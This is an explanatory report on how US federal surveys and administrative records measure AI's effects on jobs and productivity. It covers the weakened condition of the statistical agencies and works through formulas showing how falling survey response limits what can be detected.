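# Measuring AI's effects on jobs and the economy as public statistics weaken

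## What is to be measured, and which public statistics measure it

Measuring AI's economic effects means finding out how many firms and workers use AI, whether it takes work away from people, and whether it lets the economy produce more for each hour worked. In the United States, most of the evidence comes from federal surveys of households and employers, and from the tax records that employers file. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau do most of the collecting. They designed most of these statistics for other purposes, such as tracking recessions, long before generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) came into general use. The statistics have also deteriorated because fewer households and employers answer the surveys and the agencies have fewer staff.

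### The November 2026 jobs report

On December 4, 2026, BLS estimated that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. BLS also lowered its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 78,000 jobs, reducing September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%.

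The rate fell because people left the labor force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force. BLS counts people without a job as unemployed only if they were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, with an exception for workers who expect their employer to recall them. Someone who gives up looking is removed from both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate falls. In October there were 7.068 million unemployed people in a labor force of 170.683 million, or 4.14%. In November the labor force shrank by about 178,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). If all 178,000 had been unemployed people who stopped looking, the new rate would be 6.890 million divided by 170.505 million, or 4.04%.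 That would account for the whole drop without any increase in employment, though it is a simplification because 178,000 is the net result of much larger movements in and out of the labor force. The share of the population with a job did not change, according to *A weakening labor market* (Gould).

AI could have affected these numbers in several ways at once. If AI did work that a firm would otherwise have hired someone to do, it held the job count down. Spending on AI pushed the count up, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, thought productivity growth was making up for slow hiring, and AI may be one source of that growth. A worker who lost a job to AI and then gave up looking would have helped lower the unemployment rate. The report alone can't separate these effects, because neither of its two surveys includes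 a question about AI, and employers don't report why their headcount changes.

Weak job growth had plenty of possible explanations besides AI. Brown noted that with fewer immigrants arriving, the economy may need far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) examined the industries where AI ought to have the largest effect. Employment had fallen over the year by 4.9% in motion pictures and 1.6% in publishing, but mergers had also cut jobs in both industries. Employment in professional, scientific and technical services had grown by 1.0%. Only insurance, which had lost 77,200 jobs (2.6%), looked to him like a plausible case of substantial job loss from AI.

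Sampling error could also explain the headline figure. The job count comes from the payroll survey, which covers a sample of employers each month, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different count. The technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the release for October, gives a margin of about 122,000 either way on a monthly change in jobs, at 90% confidence. November's estimate is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. The margin on a monthly change in the unemployment rate is about 0.3 percentage points when unemployment is near 6%, and a little narrower at 4%, but still wider than November's fall of 0.1 points.

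### Diffusion, displacement and productivity

The question "what is AI doing to the economy?" is really about three quantities, and each needs its own data.

Diffusion is how far AI has spread. Statisticians usually express it as an adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that use AI under a stated definition of use. The rate depends a good deal on that definition. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Goldschlag notes that respondents may not understand a technical definition, and that workers whose software has AI built into it may not know they use AI. A yes-or-no question also counts a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around one. Measuring diffusion requires asking firms and workers directly or looking at what they buy, because data on jobs do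 not show it.

Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of hiring that would have happened, because AI does the work. The lost hiring makes displacement hard to measure, since employers keep no record of the people they would have hired. To estimate displacement, researchers need figures on employment, hires and departures by occupation, because AI takes over particular kinds of task and the same task occurs in many industries. The figures must go back far enough to show hiring before AI affected it. Researchers also need to identify which workers AI could have affected. They can use data on which employers have adopted AI, but more often they use an exposure score, a number for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does.

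Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so its growth is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours. If output rises by 3% and hours by 1%, productivity rises by about 2%. Measuring it requires estimates of the value of everything the economy produces and of the hours worked, and the payroll survey is a main source for the hours. If that survey overstates the growth of hours by half a percentage point, measured productivity growth will be half a point too low.

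These quantities need not move together. A firm can adopt AI and hire more people because its business grows, and productivity can rise because of new machinery or the closure of weak firms.

### The federal sources

Beech (2026) reviewed the relevant federal data for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The table combines her account with Goldschlag's and the BLS technical note.

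| Source | Who supplies the answers | Size | Frequency | Delay | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | Households | About 60,000 | Monthly | About three weeks | No |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Businesses and government agencies | About 119,000, with 622,000 worksites and 26% of payroll jobs | Monthly | About three weeks | No |
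| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Employers | About 16,000 worksites | Monthly | About a month | No |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Employers | Hundreds of thousands, over three years | Yearly | Until March or April of the next year | No |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Firms with employees | 1.2 million, in groups of about 200,000 | Every two weeks | Under a month | Yes, since 2023 |
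| Annual Business Survey (ABS) | Firms with employees | 300,000 to 850,000, depending on the year | Yearly | About two years | In some years |
| Unemployment insurance records | Nearly all employers, by law | About 97% of US employment | Quarterly | Several months | No |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | No one directly; the Census Bureau builds them from unemployment insurance records | Millions of worker records | Quarterly | Four to nine months | No |

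The household survey and the payroll survey both produce a monthly employment figure. The household survey counts employed people, including the self-employed and farm workers. The payroll survey counts jobs, so it counts a person with two jobs twice and omits freelancers. The payroll survey is much better for tracking the total, because a monthly change of about 122,000 jobs is large enough to distinguish from chance, while the household survey's employment figure has to move by about 650,000. The household survey's advantage is that it records each person's age, education and occupation. But its 60,000 households include few people in any one narrow group, and Goldschlag considers it unsuitable for studying, say, programmers aged 22 to 25.

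The payroll survey counts jobs by industry, meaning what the whole business produces, so it can mislead anyone tracking a particular kind of work. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) gives an example from the 1990s, when manufacturers contracted out so many factory jobs to staffing companies that it affected whether production jobs in manufacturing appeared to be rising or falling. People were still doing the work, but statisticians counted them in another industry.

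JOLTS measures the job openings, hires, quits and layoffs behind changes in total employment. This is useful for studying displacement, since a firm that lets AI take over work may stop replacing people who leave and lay nobody off. JOLTS would then show fewer hires and no extra layoffs. However, it has no breakdown by occupation, and its sample is small.

OEWS has the most detail on occupations, by industry and by area, but it shows changes slowly. BLS pools three years of employers' answers for each estimate, so measuring a change in an occupation requires comparing figures three years apart. The federal classification of occupations is also revised infrequently. Data scientists got their own category only in the 2018 revision, and until then BLS counted them among "Mathematical Occupations - All Other". The next version is due for use in 2028, so jobs that AI has created since 2018 don't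 have their own categories yet.

Only the two Census Bureau business surveys in the table have included questions about AI. The ABS has a long form and a very large sample, which allows detailed questions on what firms use AI for and how it has affected their workforce. The Census Bureau included these questions only in the survey years 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, and it published the 2023 answers, which cover 2020 to 2022, in the fall of 2024. The BTOS is quicker, with a few standing questions on AI every two weeks and a longer set from time to time. But only about 10 to 15% of each group of firms surveyed responds, or some 20,000 to 30,000 firms. When the Census Bureau divides the responses by state, it has to withhold about 28% of the figures to protect the confidentiality of individual firms. A newer survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, is due to include a question on firms'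 AI spending in its 2025 round, but by the middle of 2026 the Census Bureau had published results only for 2023.

### Surveys and administrative records

Six of the eight sources in the table are surveys, in which an agency questions a sample of households or employers and scales up the answers. The unemployment insurance records, and the QWI that the Census Bureau derives from them, are administrative data, meaning records created for another purpose that statisticians reuse. Employers report their workers and what they paid them every quarter because they owe tax to the state funds that pay unemployment benefits. The Census Bureau links these reports through Social Security numbers, so researchers can follow a worker from employer to employer over many years, including gaps between jobs.

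The law requires nearly all employers to file, so administrative data have no sampling error and little nonresponse. With millions of records, an analyst can study a group as narrow as young workers in one industry in one county. BLS also uses these records to scale up its JOLTS and OEWS survey results, and once a year it corrects the payroll survey's job count to match them, a step known as the benchmark revision.

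But these records contain only what the tax system needed. When a worker disappears from them, she may be looking for a job, or she may have retired, gone back to college, left the country or started working for herself. Researchers studying displacement need to know which of these happened, and the only way to find out is to ask her. The household survey is designed to do that. The Department of Labor's weekly counts of unemployment benefit claims are not a substitute for the survey, since BLS has estimated that in some years most unemployed people never applied. Many are ineligible, including independent contractors and people who have used up their benefits, and others don't know that they qualify.

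In most states, unemployment insurance records also lack the worker's occupation. Washington State has begun to require it, and a growing number of states collect extra details such as job titles or hours. The records also omit freelancers, although self-employed illustrators and translators are among the people one might expect AI to affect early. Freelancers' income appears in federal tax filings, which take a year or more to become usable for research.

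### Why a trend does not show its cause

If the household survey showed that the number of programmers had fallen by 10% over two years, the cause might be AI, higher interest rates, earlier overhiring, or offshoring. Goldschlag gives the example of remote work, which is harder to distinguish from AI. Occupations with high AI exposure scores tend to be those that people can do from home, so a change in hiring caused by remote work would appear in the same occupations as one caused by AI.

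Whether AI caused the fall in the number of programmers depends on how many there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead check whether the exposed group did worse than a comparison group, such as occupations with low exposure or firms that do not use AI. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. The comparison is also hard to make with public statistics, because no source has both a question about AI and data on workers' occupations. Researchers therefore use exposure scores, which are guesses about who is affected. Beech concludes that the existing federal sources cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is driving changes in the labor market.

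Employers asked why they cut jobs can miss causes outside their own companies. The Congressional Research Service describes what happened when BLS tried asking them about trade. In the early 2000s BLS asked companies that carried out mass layoffs for the cause, and from 2004 to 2011 they attributed an average of 11,000 lost jobs a year to moving work out of the country. Economists later compared industries that faced more and fewer imports from China, and associated the imports with a loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since BLS asked only about large layoffs, and a factory that loses its customers to a foreign competitor has not moved any work abroad. But that is also why the employers' figure was so low. Each employer could report its own decisions but had little idea why its orders were falling. Similarly, a translation agency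 whose clients have switched to chatbots may never have used AI itself, and if BLS asked why it had let people go, it would truthfully answer that sales were down.

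## Checking the condition of the federal statistical agencies

A statistical series can keep its name and release date while fewer people answer the survey behind it and fewer staff check the results, so anyone looking for effects of AI in a series should check its condition first. The six questions below adapt the list of risks in *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025), a report by the American Statistical Association (ASA), the main professional body of US statisticians. The ASA has monitored the 13 principal federal statistical agencies since 2023.

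- Response. What share of the sampled households or employers still answers? Below 80%, BLS policy requires a study of nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not.
- Staff. How many people has the agency lost, and has it replaced them?
- Money. Has the budget kept up with inflation?
- Leadership. Does the agency have a permanent head, and can politicians punish that person for an unwelcome number?
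- Outside review. Do independent experts see a change of method before it takes effect?
- Continuity. Has the agency missed a month, shrunk a sample or stopped publishing some of the detail?

### Response

Between October 2015 and September 2025, the household survey's response rate fell from 87% to 69%, and the payroll survey's fell from 62% to 42%. These figures come from *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review of the monthly jobs report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The household survey samples about 60,000 households, so roughly 11,000 fewer now answer each month. The payroll rate counts every employer that replies in time for BLS's third and final estimate for the month. In 2024, about a third of those employers had not yet replied when BLS published its first estimate, which is the one that makes the news.

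The household survey's response rate then fell to 64% in November 2025, the lowest on record and one point below the pandemic low, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a later report for the ASA (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). The payroll survey's response rate has levelled off at around 40%.

The reasons for the decline are less well established. *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that interviewers find it harder to reach people by phone or at the door, that people don't want to give up the time, and that they worry about their privacy. Some may fear that the government will use their answers against them. In *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*, Johnson (2026) reports the view of David Wilcox, a former research director at the Federal Reserve, that firms have grown reluctant to take part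 just as commercial sources of economic data have multiplied. All of these explanations are plausible, but Brookings does not estimate how much of the decline each one accounts for.

In 2013 the National Academies of Sciences reported that response to many US household surveys had been falling for at least two decades. Response to both jobs surveys dropped sharply when the pandemic began in 2020 and has not recovered since. The administration that cut the agencies' staff in 2025 was in office for only about the last eight months of GAO's ten-year period, so those cuts can't explain most of the decline. Johnson shows that response to employment surveys was also falling in several European countries before the pandemic, and in the United Kingdom it fell below 20% in 2022. The UK statistics office suspended its standard labor force figures from October 2023 to January 2024 and published experimental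 estimates from administrative records instead.

The cuts could still make the decline in response rates harder to reverse, because persuading a reluctant household often requires an interviewer to call again. A low response rate is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish whether the published figure is wrong. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, but none tested for it after 2021. BLS has estimated the bias in the payroll survey every year but has not published the results.

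### Staff and money

*The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) estimated in December 2025 that BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had each lost about 20% of their staff that year, and the Census Bureau about 15%. BEA compiles gross domestic product, which provides the output figures used to calculate productivity. The estimates came from press reports, staff directories and people who had recently left, because the agencies were not publishing their headcounts. A month later the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, opened a website with monthly staffing figures, which allowed Pierson and colleagues to replace the estimates with counts.

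| Agency | Employees, September 2024 | Employees, July 2026 | Change in staff | Budget, 2009 to 2026, after inflation | President's request for 2027, before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20.5% | −20.5% | −5.7% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19.3% | −8.7% (current surveys only) | −9.4% (current surveys only) |
| BEA | 473 | 374 | −20.9% | −15.0% | +3.6% |

The headcounts weight part-time and full-time workers equally, which matters for the Census Bureau because it employs many part-time interviewers. Its loss was 13.3% in full-time equivalents. The bureau had also shrunk by about 2,100 people, or 14%, in the year before September 2024.

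The administration dismissed recent hires who were still on probation, ordered staff back to the office and offered paid leave to employees who agreed to resign. The agencies therefore lost people with the newest training as well as people who had run the surveys for decades. Hiring has resumed, with BLS and the Census Bureau advertising dozens of jobs in the spring of 2026 and the Census Bureau's headcount rising by 82 between June and July. Most of the BLS jobs were entry-level, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026). Staff losses at the Census Bureau are also a problem for BLS, because Census interviewers conduct the household survey for it.

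BLS's budget was shrinking in real terms long before the staff cuts. Its budget for fiscal 2026, the year that ended in September 2026, was worth about a fifth less after inflation than its 2009 budget, and about 85% of that decline had happened by fiscal 2024. The decline took place under presidents and Congresses of both parties. In June 2024 BLS announced that it would have to cut the household survey's sample by 6% to save money, and it dropped the plan only when Congress provided an extra $6 million.

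The funding Congress grants can differ a good deal from what the administration requests. For 2026 the White House requested an 8.0% cut for BLS, but Congress raised its funding by 0.6%, which is a 1.8% cut after inflation. Congress agreed to cut BEA's funding by about 6%, and the increase requested for 2027 would not fully reverse that cut. The 2027 budget request, released in April 2026, would also move BLS from the Department of Labor to the Department of Commerce, which already houses the other two agencies.

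### Leadership and independence

On August 1, 2025, BLS published a jobs report that lowered its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, partway through her four-year term. He wrote that the figures were "rigged" to make Republicans look bad, and that she had inflated job growth before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris.

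As evidence, he cited an overstatement of about 818,000 jobs in a post reproduced in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026). But that number was BLS's own preliminary correction of its job count, which it announced in August 2024, more than two months before the vote. An official trying to help Harris would have had good reason to hold it back. The commissioner also has no part in calculating the figures, as the American Statistical Association pointed out.

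Mutikani reported a year later that no evidence of manipulation had emerged. BLS had continued to publish job losses and rising inflation under the president who fired its commissioner, McEntarfer. In August 2026, hours before the Senate confirmed the next commissioner, BLS published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to her firing. This record is good evidence against gross tampering but weaker evidence against subtler pressure, such as pressure over which programs to drop.

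The firing may have done damage even if BLS has reported every figure honestly since. Bloom and colleagues found that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply afterwards. They estimated the resulting loss of economic activity and concluded that public trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 in BLS's budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the effect of the firing is hard to separate from the effect of the weak jobs report published the same day. In polling for the ASA, the share of US adults who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September.

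Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni to succeed McEntarfer. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of BLS, had argued for publishing job figures quarterly instead of monthly. The White House withdrew the nomination after several Republican senators refused to meet him, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*.

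The president's second choice to head BLS was Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015 who was on loan to the White House Council of Economic Advisers. At his confirmation hearing on June 10, 2026, a senator asked whether he had ever believed that BLS was faking its data. He said he had not, and that technical reasons could explain the large revisions, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics does not believe data were faked* (2026). He declined to comment on the president's accusation. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on August 7, and he took office on August 11, after BLS had spent more than a year under an acting head.

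On July 1, 2026, 12 of BLS's 36 leadership positions were vacant, counting the commissioner's. The Census Bureau has had no permanent director since early 2025, and by July 2026 the president had not nominated one. In September 2025 the administration put a political appointee who had another full-time job in charge of the bureau. Eighteen of its 43 division and office heads held their posts temporarily. BEA had filled its leadership positions. In August 2026 Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees BLS, called for a hearing on the vacancies and staff losses (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny on Capitol Hill*).

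Career staff may also become easier to fire. An executive order of June 2026 removed job protections from about 8,000 federal employees who the administration says influence policy. It covers some statisticians at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets statistical standards, but does not name anyone at BLS. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS will publish the supporting research beforehand. The value of that promise depends on whether staff can reject a change without losing their jobs.

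### Outside review

In February 2025 the Departments of Labor and Commerce abolished three committees of outside experts that had advised BLS, on the grounds that they had fulfilled their purpose. The Data Users Advisory Committee included businesses, unions, news organizations and others who rely on the figures. The Technical Advisory Committee consisted of specialists in economics, statistics and survey design. The Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee advised BLS, the Census Bureau and BEA together. The administration closed ten such committees across the statistical agencies.

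The three committees had dealt with much the same problems that measuring AI now raises. One had discussed how to ask households about freelance and other unusual work arrangements. Another had discussed new questions on telework during the pandemic. Those questions are the closest recent precedent for adding a question on AI to the household survey.

BLS can still get advice informally. Its staff present work at research conferences, and in May 2026 it held open forums with economists and statisticians about the gaps in its data. GAO doubted this was enough. One BLS statistician was working on the model that estimates how many jobs new and closing businesses add or remove each month, a common source of error in the payroll survey. The statistician planned to seek comments at conferences but did not expect to find the expertise there that the Technical Advisory Committee would have had. GAO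 recommended that BLS develop a plan for getting regular outside advice. BLS did not disagree, though its officials had earlier said they lacked the resources to develop one.

### Continuity

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and BLS published September's jobs report seven weeks late, on November 20. BLS could still collect October's payroll data afterwards, because employers keep records of whom they paid. The household survey asks people what they were doing in one particular week, and nobody interviewed them about the October week. The United States therefore has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in a monthly series that goes back to 1948.

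The survey interviews the same households for several consecutive months, which lets researchers who study displacement see who moved from a job into unemployment between one month and the next. Because the October 2025 data are missing, they can't do this for September to October or October to November 2025, and they can't compare October 2026 with October 2025. The response rate was low in November 2025, right after the gap, so analysts should be careful with that month too. A second, four-day shutdown delayed January's report to February 11, 2026.

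The agencies have also cut series permanently, and several of the cuts affect data that could help in measuring AI:

- The Census Bureau planned to reduce the Annual Business Survey, which has included questions on AI, from 300,000 firms to 220,000, plus 8,000 nonprofits, when it merged it with a survey of research spending in 2026. The merged survey is to gain questions on spending on AI research.
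- BLS is replacing its monthly state estimates of job openings, hires and departures with yearly ones.
- BLS stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes, which track the prices that businesses receive. Economists need such indexes to tell whether an industry produced more or only charged more, so fewer of them means rougher productivity figures.
- BEA discontinued its account of the digital economy, and in 2025 it could not afford the tax data it normally buys for the yearly update of its accounts.

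In June 2026, the Department of Commerce barred the Census Bureau and BEA from using noise infusion, which adds small random errors to figures to protect the confidentiality of the people and firms in the data. The agencies may still withhold figures or merge categories. The Census Bureau has relied on noise infusion to publish its Quarterly Workforce Indicators for small groups of workers. If it has to withhold those figures instead, researchers will lose some of the detail that makes the source useful for studying AI.

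BEA has added things as well. In 2026 it released new estimates of the value of household production and of how income is distributed.

### How usable the figures still are

Despite all this, people who depend on the jobs report mostly think it is good enough. GAO interviewed 14 organizations and individuals with expertise on it, including the Federal Reserve Board, Goldman Sachs, the US Chamber of Commerce and two former BLS commissioners. All 14 agreed that the report met users' needs and was the best available source on national employment. Twelve agreed that its accuracy was acceptable, and the other two neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO contacted them again in January 2026, after the firing and the long shutdown, and the nine who replied had not substantially changed their views.

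BLS also met its own accuracy goals in every fiscal year from 2020 to 2025. The household survey had to be precise enough to distinguish a change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate from chance. For the payroll survey, revisions to monthly job growth had to stay within 0.1% of total employment in at least ten months of the year, and annual benchmark revisions had to average less than 0.4% over five years. BLS relaxed the monthly goal during the pandemic, and in April 2025 it loosened the household target for the future because it expected to miss the existing one. Fiscal 2025 ended on September 30, the day before the shutdown began, and GAO did not examine the shutdown's effects or how well BLS's data are protected from political interference.

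GAO's interviews covered decisions on economic policy and business, such as setting interest rates, but not long-term research. Studying AI requires finer detail, and the experts were less satisfied with that. Ten of the 14 considered the detail adequate. BLS has been publishing less of it. Between fiscal 2020 and 2025 it lowered its target for the number of monthly payroll survey estimates from 25,450 to 22,900, partly because too few employers in some industries were answering, and it missed even the lower target. It no longer reports jobs in breakfast cereal manufacturing, for example. The total for the whole economy can stay accurate despite these losses, but an effect of AI on one small industry may disappear from the published figures.

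Pierson and colleagues describe a survey from early 2026 with much gloomier results. Of more than 500 users of federal data, 93% said that changes to federal statistics had affected their work, and 54% called the effects major. The survey covered federal statistics in general, including agencies that fared far worse than BLS. The National Center for Education Statistics, for example, went from about 100 employees to three in March 2025.

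The administration says the agencies were failing before it took office. On the day of McEntarfer's firing, the White House published an article titled "BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence". Matsumoto made a more careful case to the Senate in *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), arguing that falling response rates threaten any system built on surveys and may already be making the data more variable and the revisions larger. He wants BLS to research other sources that could supplement or replace surveys, and at the hearing he mentioned payroll companies, tax withholding and state unemployment insurance records.

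Supporters and opponents of the cuts agree on much of this. The ASA, which opposed the cuts, has said that a fundamental rethinking of the federal statistical system is overdue. The evidence so far is against Matsumoto's suspicion about revisions. BLS officials told GAO they had not found that lower response made payroll revisions larger, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco reached a similar conclusion when they compared the revisions of 2022 to 2024 with those of 1990 to 2019.

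If the methods are out of date, though, the agencies need people and money to replace them, and the cuts have taken away both. Officials told GAO that tight funding, staff losses and the shutdown had slowed work on an online version of the household survey. The Internal Revenue Service's statistics division lost several new data scientists who had been leading its modernization when the administration dismissed recent hires. Meanwhile, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave BLS, the Census Bureau and BEA more work, directing them to use data they already had to study how AI creates and displaces jobs and changes wages.

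## Calculating what a survey with fewer respondents can detect

When fewer people answer a survey, its estimates become less precise because they vary more by chance, which makes real changes harder to detect. The estimates may also become biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't, and bias makes a figure wrong however many people respond. A short formula describes each problem.

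### Precision for a small group of workers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the number of employed people in some group, such as programmers under 30, has fallen between two dates. If the household survey's random sample includes n people from the group, n would vary by about √n from one sample to the next by chance alone. With 500 respondents, that is about 22 people, or 4.5%. The actual error is somewhat larger, partly because interviewers visit clusters of neighboring households, which tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, d, the ratio of the actual variance to that of a simple random sample.

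The researcher is comparing two estimates, each with its own error, and this multiplies the error by √2. BLS usually tests changes at 90% confidence, which requires a change of at least 1.645 standard errors. The minimum detectable change, the smallest one the survey can tell apart from chance, is then, as a share of the group:

minimum detectable change = 1.645 × √2 × √(d ÷ n)

For example, with 500 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, the minimum detectable change is 1.645 × 1.414 × √(1.5 ÷ 500), or about 13%. If the response rate falls from 87% to 69%, as the household survey's did between 2015 and 2025, the same sample yields 397 respondents and the minimum detectable change rises to about 14%. Losing 21% of the respondents increases the minimum detectable change by only 12% because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents.

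A survey with a threshold of 13% or 14% could still miss a decline as large as the one researchers have found in payroll records, which show a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The survey's estimate varies around the true figure and will sometimes fall short of the threshold. If employment in the group really fell by 16%, a survey with 500 respondents in the group would show a significant decline about 66% of the time, and one with 397 would show it about 58% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a decline, the true decline would have to be about 19% with 500 respondents and 22% with 397.

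The 16% decline is relative to less exposed workers, so the researcher has to estimate the change in a comparison group too. If that group is just as small, the error grows by another factor of √2 and the thresholds rise to 18% and 20%. The survey would then miss a 16% decline more than half the time.

Many of the groups that interest AI researchers have far fewer than 500 respondents. Each respondent to the household survey now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' plan for modernizing the survey, *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026). The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes, with the same assumed design effect of 1.5.

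| People in the group | Respondents now | Minimum detectable change now | Minimum detectable change 20 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 53% | 41% |
| 500,000 | 143 | 24% | 18% |
| 2 million | 571 | 12% | 9% |
| 10 million | 2,857 | 5% | 4% |

The formula is rough with only a few dozen respondents, and the true design effect varies by group. Even so, about half the workers in an occupation of 100,000 could lose their jobs before a single month's survey figures reliably showed the loss.

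Lower response explains only part of the deterioration. The sample has stayed at about 60,000 households since 1981, while the population it represents has grown by 61%, so an occupation that has stayed the same size has fewer people in the sample. Population growth has much less effect on the precision of a percentage such as the unemployment rate, whose margin of error depends mainly on the number of respondents.

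### Pooling several months

Researchers can average several months of data to get a more precise figure. If each month had a completely new sample, averaging three months would reduce the error by 42%, and the minimum detectable change for the group of 500 would fall from 13% to about 7%.

The household survey doesn't have a new sample each month. Interviewers question a household for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight, and then question it for another four. When everyone responds, three quarters of one month's households were also in the previous month's sample, and half were in the sample a year earlier. Most people's jobs don't change from one month to the next, so many of the answers in the second month repeat those in the first. If ρ is the correlation between the estimates for any two months, the error of an average over k months is:

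error of the average = error of one month × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) ÷ k)

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging three months reduces the error by 18% instead of 42%, and the minimum detectable change falls only to about 10%. Averaging a full year reduces the error more, because many of the households have been replaced by then. But a yearly average is little use for finding out when a decline began, such as whether it was before or after firms could buy a particular AI system.

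Overlap also helps to explain a BLS finding. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, cites a calculation by the BLS statistician Justin McIllece that the unemployment rate now has to be averaged over two months to be as precise as a single month's rate was when more than 90% of households responded. A fall in response from 90% to 69% increases the error by about 14%. Averaging two months with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by about 13%, which roughly cancels the increase. If the samples were independent, averaging two months would reduce the error by 29%, more than enough to make up for the lost respondents.

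The Census Bureau has a good reason for interviewing the same households again. When a researcher subtracts one month's estimate from the next, much of the error the two months share cancels out:

error of a change = error of one month × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the estimates for two consecutive months have a correlation of 0.5, the change between them is as precise as either estimate. The Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement B* (2025), a filing to the White House budget office, explains that this rotation gives reliable estimates of monthly change with a much smaller sample than a yearly rotation would need. The design is good for spotting the start of a recession but less suited to building up a large sample of one occupation over many months.

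### The loosened target for the unemployment rate

Until April 2025, BLS aimed for enough precision that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate would be statistically significant at 90% confidence. It then raised the threshold to 0.3 points, and told GAO that the main reason was lower response rates. Both targets assume 6% unemployment so that BLS can compare precision across years. Sampling error is smaller when unemployment is lower, so at 4% the new threshold is equivalent to about 0.25 points.

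In a labor force of 170.5 million, 0.2 points is about 340,000 people and 0.3 points is about 510,000. Because precision depends on the square root of the number of respondents, a survey that just met the old target could lose more than half its respondents and still meet the new one.

It isn't clear whether the survey still met the old target when BLS changed it. GAO reported that it did, but in *The Effect of Declining Response Rates on CPS and LAUS Estimates*, presented to an advisory committee in December 2023, McIllece said the survey could no longer reliably identify a change of 0.20 percentage points at 6% unemployment. Both could be right if the real threshold was slightly above 0.20 and BLS rounded it down, but that is a guess.

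BLS also estimates that a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the unemployment rate by 0.1 points. At 3,500 people per respondent, a labor force of 170.5 million corresponds to about 48,700 respondents, and 0.1% of that is 49. The unemployment rate fell by 0.1 points in November 2026, from 4.1% to 4.0%.

Suppose AI put an additional 40,000 people a month out of work, and all of them kept looking for jobs. The unemployment rate would rise by about 0.02 points a month, far too little to detect in any single report. After a year the total would reach 480,000 people, or 0.28 points, roughly the smallest change the survey can detect. An economist would also have to rule out other causes of a change that size.

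Precision may fall further in early 2027. Miller and Pitts found that the overall response rate dropped sharply after the 2025 shutdown but had returned to its earlier downward trend by February 2026. They also found that households that joined the survey after the shutdown were responding less than the trend predicted, in 12 of the 13 cases they could measure. Households that had joined before the shutdown were responding more than expected, which offset this in the overall rate, but the last of them leave the sample by January 2027.

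The Census Bureau sent no advance letters before the November 2025 interviews, which may explain the low response at the start. But it resumed its normal procedures in December, so the missing letters don't explain why households that joined later also responded less.

### Nonresponse bias

Nonresponse bias depends on how many people fail to answer and how different they are from those who do:

nonresponse bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

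Suppose 69% of a sample responds, and unemployment is 4% among respondents and 5% among nonrespondents. The survey reports 4%, but the true rate is 4.31%, so the bias is 0.31 × (4 − 5), or −0.31 percentage points. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so doubling the number of households would not change the bias.

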